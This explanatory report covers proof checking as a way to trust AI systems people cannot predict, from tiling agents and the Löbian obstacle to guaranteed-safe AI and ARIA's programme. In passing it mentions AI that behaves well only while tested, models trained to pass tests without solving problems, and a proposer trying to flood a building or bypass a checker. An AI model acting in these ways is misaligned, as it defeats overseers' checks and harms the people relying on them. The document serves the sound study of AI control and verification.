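# Checking proofs of safety instead of predicting a smarter agent's behavior

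## Why a smarter agent's choices cannot be predicted, and what a proof can offer instead

Proof checking is one proposed way for people to trust an AI system whose behavior they cannot foresee. The system may act only when it supplies a mathematical proof that the action meets a definition of safety that people wrote beforehand, and a simple program confirms that the proof is valid. The idea has two main sources. In 2013, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of advanced AI, published work on "tiling agents," imagined AI systems that build new versions of themselves and prove things about those versions before switching them on. From 2023 on, a family of proposals called guaranteed-safe AI assigned the checking to people outside the AI. Both lines of work start from the observation that people cannot predict what a smarter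 agent will choose.

### Vinge's principle

The observation is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge once submitted a story similar to one he had long wanted to write, about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's recollection of the letter is reprinted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. An author can say that a character is a genius, but to write down the genius's plan, the author has to think of it first. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) extended the point to other writers. Those who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their extrapolations kept leading to minds greater than their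 own.

IBM's chess program Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997. If one of its programmers could have predicted Deep Blue's move in every position, that programmer could have played those moves against Kasparov and done exactly as well as the machine. None of the programmers could play at that level, so none of them could predict its move in every position. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends this to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. People who build an agent more intelligent than themselves must therefore usually approve its design without knowing its exact future actions. This report uses "Vinge's principle" to mean that consequence.

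The argument is nearly true by definition, but it only rules out predicting every move correctly. A programmer could still foresee many individual moves, such as an obvious recapture. The argument also doesn't apply to games simple enough to be solved. KQED, explaining how Deep Blue worked, notes that checkers and Connect-4 are solved: in checkers both players can force a draw, and in Connect-4 the first player can force a win. No opponent can play better than someone who already knows the best possible play. Chess has too many positions for anyone to know the best play in all of them, and the same is presumably true of almost anything one would want a very capable AI to do.

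A reader commenting on Arbital raises a different objection, that Deep Blue is only a program, so a person with enough paper could carry out its calculations by hand and learn its move. This is true, and the entry allows for it by specifying prediction "without machine aid". But the person would be running Deep Blue extremely slowly and learning about one position at a time. To approve the program in advance, they would have to repeat the work for every position it might ever face. The comment does show that "smarter" in this argument can mean little more than "faster". Help from another machine doesn't remove the difficulty either. Arbital's *Deep Blue* mentions that modern chess programs play much better than Deep Blue with much less computing power. A programmer could use one to judge Deep Blue's moves, but would then be relying on a program whose own choices are even harder to predict.

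### Knowing the aim without knowing the move

Deep Blue's programmers knew how it picked a move. It used minimax search, which meant that it looked many moves ahead, assumed that the opponent would always make the best available reply, and chose the move that left the opponent's best reply as weak as possible. Because they knew the procedure, the programmers had good reason to expect Deep Blue to steer toward winning positions. As they improved the search, they could be more confident of the result, but they could say less about which move it would make next.

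You can know more about how a game will end than about the moves that will lead there. Arbital explains this with an imaginary second player, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you assign a probability to each legal move. If you have no idea what it will play, you can give each of the 20 possible opening moves 5 percent. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using your probabilities. Your predictions for any single turn are the same for both players, yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. The difference is clearest after a move you thought unlikely. If RandomBlue played it, the move is probably bad and your prospects improve. Your prospects get worse if Deep Blue played it, because Deep Blue plays a move only if it has scored that move above every alternative, so the surprise suggests that it found something you had missed. You know this rule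 for selecting moves, and no list of move probabilities contains it.

Vingean reflection is reasoning from the rule an agent uses to select its outputs to the likely consequences, without knowing the exact outputs. An agent can reason this way about other agents or about its own future self. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of a driver who plans the route to a new city but not each step on arrival, and trusts a later self to work out the rest. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* points out that a chess program is in the same position when it decides whether to think for another minute. It has to decide without knowing what it will find, because if it already knew, it would not need the extra minute.

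Standard decision theory handles reasoning about smarter agents badly. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for MIRI, give the example of backward induction, in which a reasoner evaluates a later decision-maker by working out what it would do in each case. An agent that could do this for its successor (an agent that it builds, or a modified version of itself) would already know all the successor's actions, so the successor would not be smarter in any way. Demski and Garrabrant attribute the problem to the usual assumption in rational choice theory that a reasoner sees every logical consequence of what it knows. For such a reasoner, knowing that its future self will choose well is equivalent to knowing which action it will choose. Vingean reflection requires an agent to conclude that its future self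 will choose well without knowing which action that will be.

In the tiling-agents work this requirement becomes a rule about the form of statements: a successor's observations, internal states and actions may appear only inside quantifiers, that is, in phrases such as "for all actions". Chess again supplies a simple case. Consider the statement:

*For every position p and every move m: if the program plays m in p, then m is legal in p.*

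A programmer can prove from the code that Deep Blue will only play legal moves. The program picks its move from a list, and another part of the program adds a move to that list only after testing it against the rules of chess. This argument covers every position without mentioning any particular move. The same method can prove something more ambitious, that the program never plays a move if it gave another move a higher score. A programmer can't prove from the code that the program will beat Kasparov, because that depends on Kasparov and on whether high scores really go with good positions. Deep Blue is also an easy example, since its programmers wrote the search themselves and the rules of chess define winning exactly.

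### Proof, soundness and certificate

The programmer's argument about legal moves is informal. A formal proof is a finite list of statements in an exact language. Each statement either is an axiom, which anyone may write down without argument, or follows from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules. The last statement is the one to be proved. Under one common rule, "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". The language, axioms and rules make up a proof system.

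Checking such a list is mechanical. A program tests whether each line is an axiom or follows by a rule, without needing to understand why the proof works or how anyone found it, and its work grows roughly with the length of the list. Finding the proof is harder, because at each step there are endless possible next lines and most of them lead nowhere. For any consistent proof system strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic, no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists.

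Testing whether 8,051 is prime shows the same gap between finding an answer and checking it. Someone who tries the primes in order as divisors will find one that works, 83, on the twenty-third try. Someone who is given the pair 83 and 97 only has to multiply them to see that 8,051 is not prime. This check works whether the pair came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a person who hoped to deceive.

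Proofs are attractive for dealing with an agent smarter than oneself because they can be checked without regard to who or what produced them. An untrusted proposer, the system that suggests an action or a program together with evidence for it, can supply all the ingenuity. Only the checker, the program that tests the evidence, must be trusted. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) traces this arrangement to LCF, a proof program that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s, and finds it in current tools such as Lean, in which mathematicians and programmers write proofs for a computer to check. In Amin's account, the proposer may be a person, a search procedure or a large language model, and the checker treats them all alike. The evidence can also be weaker than a formal proof, such as a record of a trial run in a sealed environment. A "certificate" is a proof, or other checkable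 evidence, that an action, program or design meets a stated condition.

A checker establishes only that a proof follows the rules of its proof system. The conclusion is guaranteed to be true only if that system is sound, meaning that every statement it can prove is true. If a single axiom contradicts the others, every statement becomes provable in ordinary logic, including "this action is safe" for every action. A correctly working checker would accept all of those proofs. A bug in the checker could also lead it to accept false claims, so its designers try to keep it small enough for people to inspect.

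People have reasons to believe a standard proof system is sound, such as its long use and the plainness of its axioms. An agent that relies only on proofs cannot use these reasons, and a consistent system of the relevant strength cannot prove its own soundness. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle in the tiling-agents work.

Soares and Fallenstein use formal proof as their model of trust because engineers already turn to formal logic where they want extreme reliability, as in autopilot software. They argue that an agent about to build something smarter than itself would have at least as much reason for care. MIRI's *New report*, which announced a further paper on Vingean reflection by the same two researchers, says real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs, but defends proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. The tiling-agents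 work therefore used proof mainly as a theoretical tool, whereas guaranteed-safe AI would require people to obtain and check certificates for actual systems.

### What a certificate can be about

How much a proof can do for trust depends on what it proves. In the simplest case, the proposer names one action, and the certificate shows that this action meets the safety condition in the present situation. Vinge's principle matters much less here, because the checker sees the action before anyone carries it out, so nobody has to predict it. The proof may still need to cover all the ways the world could respond, and each new action needs a new proof.

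A certificate can also cover a whole program, or a policy, meaning a rule that fixes an action for every input. It then has the same form as the statement about legal chess moves: for every input, any action the program takes in response meets the condition. People need to check the certificate only once, as long as they leave the program unchanged. Soares and Fallenstein think that existing verification techniques could show that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but they consider verifying an artificial general that has to run an entire war a different problem altogether. The general has far more freedom and more opportunity to find strategies that nobody considered when writing the rules. A "for all" statement about the general would have much the same form, but it would be hard to write a condition that still means the right thing across everything the general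 might do, and then to prove that the general meets it.

The most demanding certificate concerns the design of an agent that will itself act on proofs. Such an agent has no fixed list of responses for anyone to examine. It will do whatever it can later prove to be safe, and it has not found those proofs yet. Whoever approves the design therefore has to establish something like this:

*For every action a: if the successor finds a valid proof that a is safe, then a is safe.*

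LessWrong's *Tiling agents* describes trust between logical agents as a formal proof that the reasoning of all later agents is sound, meaning that their conclusions will be true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes a license to perform one particular action from general permission to delegate actions to a second agent. General permission is harder to grant because it covers judgments that the second agent has yet to make. The same difficulty arises for a machine that rewrites its own source code, and one response the paper considers is to put some parts of the code off limits.

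A certificate for a single action can turn into one for a design. If the action is "switch on this new agent", a proof that it is safe has to account for everything the new agent will do. In that case, checking one action at a time doesn't avoid the problem that Vinge's principle describes, and it matters a good deal who operates the checker and what the AI is allowed to propose.

In the tiling-agents work, the agent that must accept the proof is part of the chain and reasons in a system much like its successor's. In guaranteed-safe AI, people control the checker and the AI supplies the proofs. What does this arrangement change, and which of the earlier difficulties does it remove? What can still go wrong after a certificate passes an honest and correct checker?

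## The first view: an outside checker makes prediction unnecessary

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI accept that nobody can foresee a smarter agent's choices, but they think people don't need to. Under their plan, an AI's proposal takes effect only after a trusted program has checked a proof that the proposal is safe. People then don't have to guess what the AI will propose or find out whether it means well.

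Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) give the boldest form of this idea in *Provably safe systems*. The paper covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and the more capable systems that may follow. They argue that such a system cannot prove a false theorem, however intelligent it becomes. This is true as long as the proof system is sound.

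### Code that carries its own proof

The arrangement was first worked out for a problem in operating systems. The kernel, the core of an operating system, can access all of the computer's memory. An application may run a small program inside the kernel, such as a packet filter, which decides whether the application should receive each packet of data arriving from the network. Running the filter there saves time, but a faulty or hostile filter could damage anything in the kernel. One popular remedy in the 1990s, safe but slow, was to write filters in a restricted language and have the kernel interpret them, checking each memory access as it happened.

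In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee made the supplier of a filter responsible for proving it safe. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, which defines the memory a filter may read or write. The supplier sends machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds in their experiments, and then runs the code at full speed with no further checks. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) gives more of the theory and reports that these filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones written for the interpreter.

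The kernel uses the code and the policy to compute a logical statement whose truth guarantees that every memory access is allowed. It accepts only a proof of that statement, so the supplier cannot choose what to prove. If somebody tampers with the code on the way, the statement changes and the old proof will normally fail. In the rare case where the proof still fits, the altered code also obeys the policy.

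Whoever runs the kernel can accept code without trusting its supplier, but has to trust the soundness of the safety policy and the proof-checking program, which Necula thought could be as short as a couple of pages. A simple program could find proofs for all the packet filters, which had no loops, but Necula and Lee named proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

### Letting AI write the code and the proof

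Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to remove that obstacle. They divide the work into discovering an algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. People keep control of the specification, with AI helping them notice what they have left out. AI may do everything else except write the checker.

They also expect that most of the programs people finally use will not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy for proofs. A network would learn a task, and an AI would then turn what the network had learned into ordinary code. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given a few months later, Tegmark (2023) described a toy example. He and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool extracted from it a Python program that did the same thing. The two then proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs,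 that the program adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training data.

The proposal covers machines as well as software. Processors would run only programs that came with a proof that they met the required standard, and DNA synthesizers and drones would likewise accept only instructions with such a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it by drone. A proof requirement at any of these stages could stop the attack, even if the AI that designed the virus did everything the terrorists wanted.

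The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", and the case for "only" starts from Gödel's completeness theorem. According to the theorem, any statement that holds in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if there is no proof that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This is correct, since one could in principle check every state. But the theorem only guarantees that a proof exists. A proof that checked every state of an ordinary computer would be far too long to write down, and a system can be safe without any human or AI having found a shorter one. The argument therefore gives a reason to worry about systems that lack proofs, but much less reason to expect that useful systems will have them.

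Even a shorter proof might be far too long for a person to follow, but Tegmark and Omohundro reply that nobody needs to follow it. Metamath, a language for formal proofs, has a checker of about 300 lines of Python that can test any proof in standard set theory. People can read that code and leave checking the proof to the machine. In one place the paper mentions only the checker's code as something people must understand, and in another it adds the specification. The longer list is more accurate, because people still have to check that the proved statement is the one they wanted and that it describes the actual program. In proof-carrying code, for example, they must also trust the procedure that turns machine code into a logical statement.

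### World model, specification and verifier

A packet filter's policy concerns memory, which the computer's designers understand completely. For an AI that acts in the wider world, people also have to describe that world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) provides a general framework for doing so. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, and the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

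The paper starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Testers can try only some of the possible inputs, and a system that can recognize a test might behave well until testing ends. The paper compares AI safety with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had a deeper theory.

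The framework has three parts besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a guarantee that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that no violation can occur, or an upper limit on the probability of one. "Verifier" here covers both searching for the guarantee and checking it.

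People need a world model because they care mostly about how the AI's output affects the world. Without one, they could prove that a program never issues a certain command, but they couldn't prove that nobody gets hurt. The model has to cover every effect relevant to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few.

In the paper's formal version, a world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI then observes. A policy *π* chooses actions based on the past. The specification gives each pair (*π*, *m*) a value from 0 to 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that value. The system is guaranteed safe if the result falls within a range that people have agreed to permit. Ideally, they should set it through public deliberation, because it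 expresses how much risk a society will accept.

This approach depends largely on whether the world is easier to describe than the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than any policy for playing it well. If other domains are like chess in this way, people can model the domain without explaining the agent. The paper treats this as an empirical question to settle separately for each domain.

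### A worked example: the water tank

Suppose a tank must always hold between 10 and 90 litres. Each minute, an AI called the proposer picks an inflow *u* from 0 to 10 litres. Households draw off *d* litres that minute, an amount between 2 and 6 that nobody knows in advance. Within each minute, water enters and leaves at a steady rate, so if the level is within limits at the start and end, it is within limits in between.

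If the tank holds *L* litres at the start of the minute, it will hold *L* + *u* − *d* at the end. The lowest possible result is *L* + *u* − 6, which must be at least 10. The highest is *L* + *u* − 2, which must be at most 90. Both conditions hold exactly when

*16 ≤ L + u ≤ 92.*

This is the test the checker applies. It makes an action safe for every possible demand, including the least convenient one.

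Some inflow always passes. If the tank holds less than 16 litres, the system adds just enough to bring it to 16, which takes at most 6 litres because the level is never below 10. If the tank holds 16 or more, it adds nothing. In either case *L* + *u* lies between 16 and 90. The system can use this rule whenever the proposer offers nothing acceptable, so rejecting a proposal never leaves the tank without a safe action.

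Any rule that always passes the test keeps the tank safe forever, and the proof is by induction. The tank starts within its limits. If it is within its limits at the start of a minute and the inflow passes the test, it is still within them at the end of that minute, whatever the households do. The same reasoning applies to every later minute.

The proof holds however *u* is chosen. The proposer could be a simple rule that aims for 50 litres, or a very capable AI that has noticed patterns in electricity prices and fills the tank at hours that look senseless to its owners. The checker needs only the current level and the proposed inflow. When the tank holds between 16 and 82 litres, the checker accepts every inflow from 0 to 10, so over a day the AI could follow an enormous number of inflow schedules that nobody has predicted. At 88 litres, the checker accepts only inflows of up to 4. If a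 proposer were trying to flood the building, the checker would refuse its dangerous proposals without anyone having to detect its intentions.

People could also certify a whole program in advance by proving that the inflow it chooses passes the test at every level from 10 to 90. This has the same form as the proof that a chess program only plays legal moves.

The example still requires prediction. The inequality depends on predictions about pipes and households, namely that the level will rise by the inflow and fall by the demand, and that demand will stay between 2 and 6 litres. The checker removes only the need to predict which inflow the proposer will choose.

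### Treating people as sets of possible behaviors

The range from 2 to 6 litres also illustrates a way to handle human beings in world models. Many world models will have to include people, but an accurate model of a person would itself be an extremely capable AI, probably one that nobody could understand. Dalrymple and colleagues propose describing each person by a set of possible behaviors and requiring the safety proof to hold for all of them, so that nobody has to say which behavior will occur or even how likely each one is. In the tank model, the proof must hold whether the households draw 2 litres every minute, draw 6, or alternate in any pattern.

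However, a wider set leaves the AI with fewer permitted actions. If demand could be anything from 0 to 10 litres, a safe inflow would still exist at every tank level, but with 10 litres in the tank, the only safe inflow would be the maximum of 10. If demand could reach 12, no inflow would be safe at that level, because even the maximum could leave the tank at 8. The tank example has only one number to bound. For something like advice to a government, a set wide enough to include everything people might do in response could easily rule out all useful actions, and a narrower set could leave out the behavior that matters.

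### How strong each part can be

A system can have each of the three parts in a stronger or weaker form. The paper ranks the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A selection of the levels shows the range:

| | World model (levels 0 to 5) | Safety specification (levels 0 to 7) | Verifier (levels 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data (0) | None (0) | No quantitative guarantee (0) |
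| Weak | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Natural language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect (2) | A standard set of tests (2) |
| Stronger | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | Parts written by AI, all audited by people (5) | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever (6) |
| Highest | None needed; the specification holds in every possible world (5) | Everything people might want, in all contexts (7) | A sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

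The tank does well on these scales because it is simple. Engineers can write its world model by hand, which Dalrymple and colleagues place at level 4 or 5. Its specification covers one limited property, which puts it at level 3, and its proof is short enough to reach level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. At level 9, the limit on failure is sound, but the proof may be unreadable. They think this level is enough for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check them.

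A single system can mix levels, for example by having a rigorous model of its own sensors and a much looser one of the people around it. The specification must be possible to satisfy completely, unlike a goal that an AI tries to maximize. Once the tank is certain to stay between 10 and 90 litres, more extreme action would not satisfy the specification any better.

Some critics doubt that people can produce good enough world models or specifications for powerful AI. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include a measure of its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This last argument supports the existence of such a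 model, but it doesn't establish that people could inspect one and know that it was accurate.

### When the model turns out to be wrong

The paper gives a formula for how model errors weaken a guarantee. If the world model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe under the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. If the tank model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each minute, the guarantee for one day is about 99.9 percent. For a year, or 525,600 minutes, it falls to about 59 percent.

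Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest that people might approve a system for only a limited period, after which it shuts down or goes into a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period also makes the proof easier, since it has to cover less of the future. In the tank, a 30-day permit would carry a guarantee of about 96 percent. Renewing the permit twelve times without learning anything new would leave the year's total risk roughly unchanged. Renewals help because people can use each one to compare the model with what has happened and correct it.

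Between renewals, a monitor can compare observations with the model and switch the AI off if they disagree. Switching it off may itself be dangerous, as it would be if the AI were driving a car, so the paper calls for a trustworthy backup system that can bring things to a safe state. For self-driving cars, it proposes a backup with a more limited specification that relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

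The same idea works for the tank. Suppose a meter shows that households drew 8 litres in one minute, which the model had ruled out. If the level plus inflow had been 16, the tank now holds 8 litres and has broken its limits. The monitor detects the error too late to save the original guarantee, but it can still hand over to a backup controller with an easier task. If the tank can physically hold 100 litres, the backup must only keep it from running dry or overflowing while demand is between 0 and 10 litres a minute. It tops the tank up to 10 litres whenever the level is lower and otherwise adds nothing. The level at the handover is between 6 and 92 litres, so the same kind of induction as before shows that it stays between 0 and 100. If demand can exceed 10 litres a minute, this guarantee fails as well.

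### Why the gate is different from a box

Earlier writers proposed "boxing" a powerful AI, which means isolating it and restricting the kinds of contact it has with the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is similar, since it also prevents the AI from acting on the world directly. The difference, they say, is that a box limits the type of channel, for instance by allowing only text, whereas a guaranteed-safe system lets an output through only after formal verification.

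A text channel can carry a helpful answer or a dangerous one, so a person has to judge each message, and a smarter AI may be able to mislead that person. The tank's checker evaluates an inflow by its effect on the water level, using an inequality that persuasion can't change. People still need to add containment methods, because the checker can't stop an AI that finds another way to reach the valve. The framework doesn't specify which methods to add.

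### What the proponents said in 2025 and 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme based on this approach with £59 million. Dalrymple directed it at first, and Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with him, has since taken over. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

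The first change was to the source of the proofs. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested training an AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it could find proofs while knowing too little about the world to seek power in it. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for the programme, because general-purpose models were likely to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Using general-purpose models makes proofs easier to obtain, but the system proposing them will probably know a great deal about the world, so safety depends more on the checker and on keeping the AI from bypassing it.

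Dalrymple gave another reason to connect AI with proof checkers. Developers often train models to write code that passes tests, and a model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. This is much harder to do when a trusted checker requires a proof that covers all cases.

The second change was more of a setback. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available." A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI behind it, so proofs about that AI's outputs don't help if others can run a comparably capable model without one. Tegmark and Omohundro had anticipated this problem and proposed hardware that refuses to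 run unproved programs, but their plan would need a worldwide standard.

ARIA's programme now concentrates on using AI to produce verified software and hardware that can withstand attacks, including attacks by other AI systems. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The proposer and checker are still separate. For systems too complicated for a handwritten proof, Ammann describes training a neural network to serve as the certificate. The network represents a function with properties that imply the system is stable, such as a value that keeps falling as the system runs. Finding such a function is hard, so AI searches for it, and a small trusted checker confirms that it has those properties.

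Tegmark also kept to the original idea in a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, where he compared using neural networks to asking a scientist for help with a rocket. If Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly to the space station, people would ask him for the method as code and verify it, rather than put him at the controls. By then, Tegmark was working with others on verifying the messaging app Signal.

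Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, people will have to place more of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and audit both carefully. The plan also leaves open how much AI will help, which still depends on how well aligned and reliable the models are. A sound checker will reject false proofs from an untrustworthy AI, but it can't make that AI supply the proofs people need.

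## The second view: an agent that builds agents must trust proofs it has not seen

In the water-tank example, the checker sees every inflow before the valve opens. An AI that builds another AI has a harder task, because it must decide whether to switch on a successor that will keep finding proofs and acting on them long afterwards. A proof that this is safe must cover reasoning that nobody has done yet.

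Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that the most direct way to write such a proof fails even when the two agents use the same proof system, the case where trust ought to be easiest. They were considering an AI that improves itself many times. People might examine the first version carefully, but later versions will do most of what matters, and those versions will be safe only if the first one judged its successors well. The researchers therefore looked for a design that tiles, meaning that an agent of this design can approve a successor of the same design, which can approve another, without limit.

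### What the builder has to prove

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use an example with two registers, places where a computer stores a number. An agent earns 20 dollars if it fills them with numbers that add to 8 and multiply to 12. It earns nothing if it leaves them alone, and it loses 1,000 dollars if it gets the numbers wrong. The agent should therefore fill the registers only if it is more than 98 percent sure that its numbers are right.

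The right numbers are 2 and 6. Suppose that the builder hasn't worked this out and wants a successor to do it. The successor searches for proofs in a proof system called *T*. It writes a pair of numbers only after finding a proof that the pair is correct, and otherwise leaves the registers alone. The builder also reasons in *T*, and its argument for switching the successor on has three lines:

1. *For every pair: if the successor writes it, then T contains a proof that the pair is correct.*
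2. *For every pair: if T contains a proof that the pair is correct, then the pair is correct.*
3. *So, for every pair: if the successor writes it, then the pair is correct.*

The builder can establish the first line by reading the successor's program, because the instruction that fills the registers runs only after a proof has passed the check. This is consistent with Vinge's principle because the line covers all pairs, so the builder doesn't need to know which one the successor will choose. The third line follows from the first two. The second line states that *T* is sound for claims of this kind, and the builder would have to prove it in *T* itself.

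The pair 1 and 1 shows why this is a problem. The second line implies that if *T* contains a proof that 1 and 1 are correct, then they are correct. They aren't, and *T* can prove this, so the builder could prove that *T* contains no proof that they are correct. But an inconsistent *T* would prove everything, including that 1 and 1 add up to 8, so the builder would have shown that *T* is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic.

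The builder therefore cannot rule out that its successor will prove that 1 and 1 are correct and then lose 1,000 dollars. Nobody who trusts *T* thinks this will happen. Soares and Fallenstein describe the inference we would like the builder to make: the successor reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound too. A person would find this natural, but an agent that accepts only what it can prove in *T* cannot accept the step "my reasoning is sound".

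The problem is easy to avoid in this example. The successor could add and multiply the two numbers before writing them, and the builder could prove from the successor's program that it never writes a wrong pair. But the registers represent goals that can't be checked this way, where the successor has to rely on an argument about what its action will lead to.

### Löb's theorem

The pair 1 and 1 was a convenient choice because *T* can prove that it is wrong. One might hope that *T* could at least vouch for its proofs of statements it has not settled. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that it can't. Write □*φ* for "*T* contains a proof of *φ*", where *φ* is any statement. Löb's theorem is:

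*If T proves "□φ → φ", then T proves φ.*

*T* can prove "if *T* can prove *φ*, then *φ* is true" only when it can already prove *φ*, so the assurance adds nothing.

The proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself: "If *T* contains a proof of this sentence, then *φ*." Gödel's methods show how to write such a sentence in the language of arithmetic. Now assume that *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*. An agent can then reason in *T* as follows:

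1. Suppose that there is a proof of *L*. Since *L* means "□*L* → *φ*", this is also a proof of "□*L* → *φ*".
2. There is a proof of □*L* as well, because *T* can verify the proof of *L* line by line and so prove that it exists.
3. Together, these two proofs give a proof of *φ*.
4. By the assumption, if there is a proof of *φ*, then *φ* is true. So *φ* is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if there is a proof of *L*, then *φ*. But this is just what *L* states, so *T* has now proved *L*.
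6. Since there is a proof of *L*, step 5 gives *φ*.

The argument works for any *φ*. If *φ* is "0 = 1", then □*φ* → *φ* means that *T* never proves a contradiction, and the result is Gödel's theorem.

The builder can accept a proof that it has in front of it, despite Löb's theorem. If the successor sends its proof that 2 and 6 are correct, the builder can check each line and reach the same conclusion by its own reasoning. It could do this for a million proofs. But it can't accept in advance whatever the successor will prove, because it would know only that a proof will exist. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, remains when memory and computing time are limited, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for agents that can handle only proofs of limited length.

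The same difficulty arises when an agent only considers its own future. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action for every situation. It departs from the default only if it receives a proof that another action has at least as high an expected utility (the average value of the results, weighted by their probabilities). The proof may come from a component the agent doesn't trust. Continuing to run the same program also counts as an action. The agent would like to use the fact that its next version will also depart from the default only if it has a proof to show that this version will do at least as well as the default. With ordinary set theory as its proof system, it can't complete this argument, even for a rewrite that is obviously fine.

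They find the same problem in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. The machine can't show that a new version using the same proof system is consistent. It also has difficulty showing that any change is better than carrying on as before. If its proof system contained a contradiction, carrying on might lead it to "prove" that some policy is good, and that policy might happen to be the best possible. The machine can't rule out this unlikely outcome, so it can't prove that a rewrite would be strictly better.

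### The button that nobody presses

The builder could add the missing line to *T* as an axiom. This is possible because an axiom can refer to the system it belongs to, but Löb's theorem makes the new system inconsistent. The agent with a default action would then be able to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default.

Fallenstein and Soares show what goes wrong with a simple example. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in the same situation at the next step. If it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. If the agent trusts that version's proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so waiting does no harm. It therefore waits, and because it reasons the same way at every later step,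 nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

An agent that uses ordinary set theory presses the button straight away. It can't prove that its next version's proofs will be true, so it can't justify waiting. In this case, the Löbian obstacle protects the agent from a mistake. A replacement for the missing line has to let an agent approve good successors without letting each agent leave the work to the next.

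### Successors that get weaker

Although a consistent system can't prove its own soundness, a stronger system may be able to prove it. Call ordinary set theory *T*₀. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with extra axioms stating that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same axioms about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, because it can prove the second line of the builder's argument for *T*₆. That successor can approve one that uses *T*₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses *T*₀ and can't approve a successor in the same way.

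Starting at a higher level makes the chain longer, but it is still finite. Even a system that combines all the finite levels doesn't help, because the first successor has to use one particular level, which leaves only finitely many steps.

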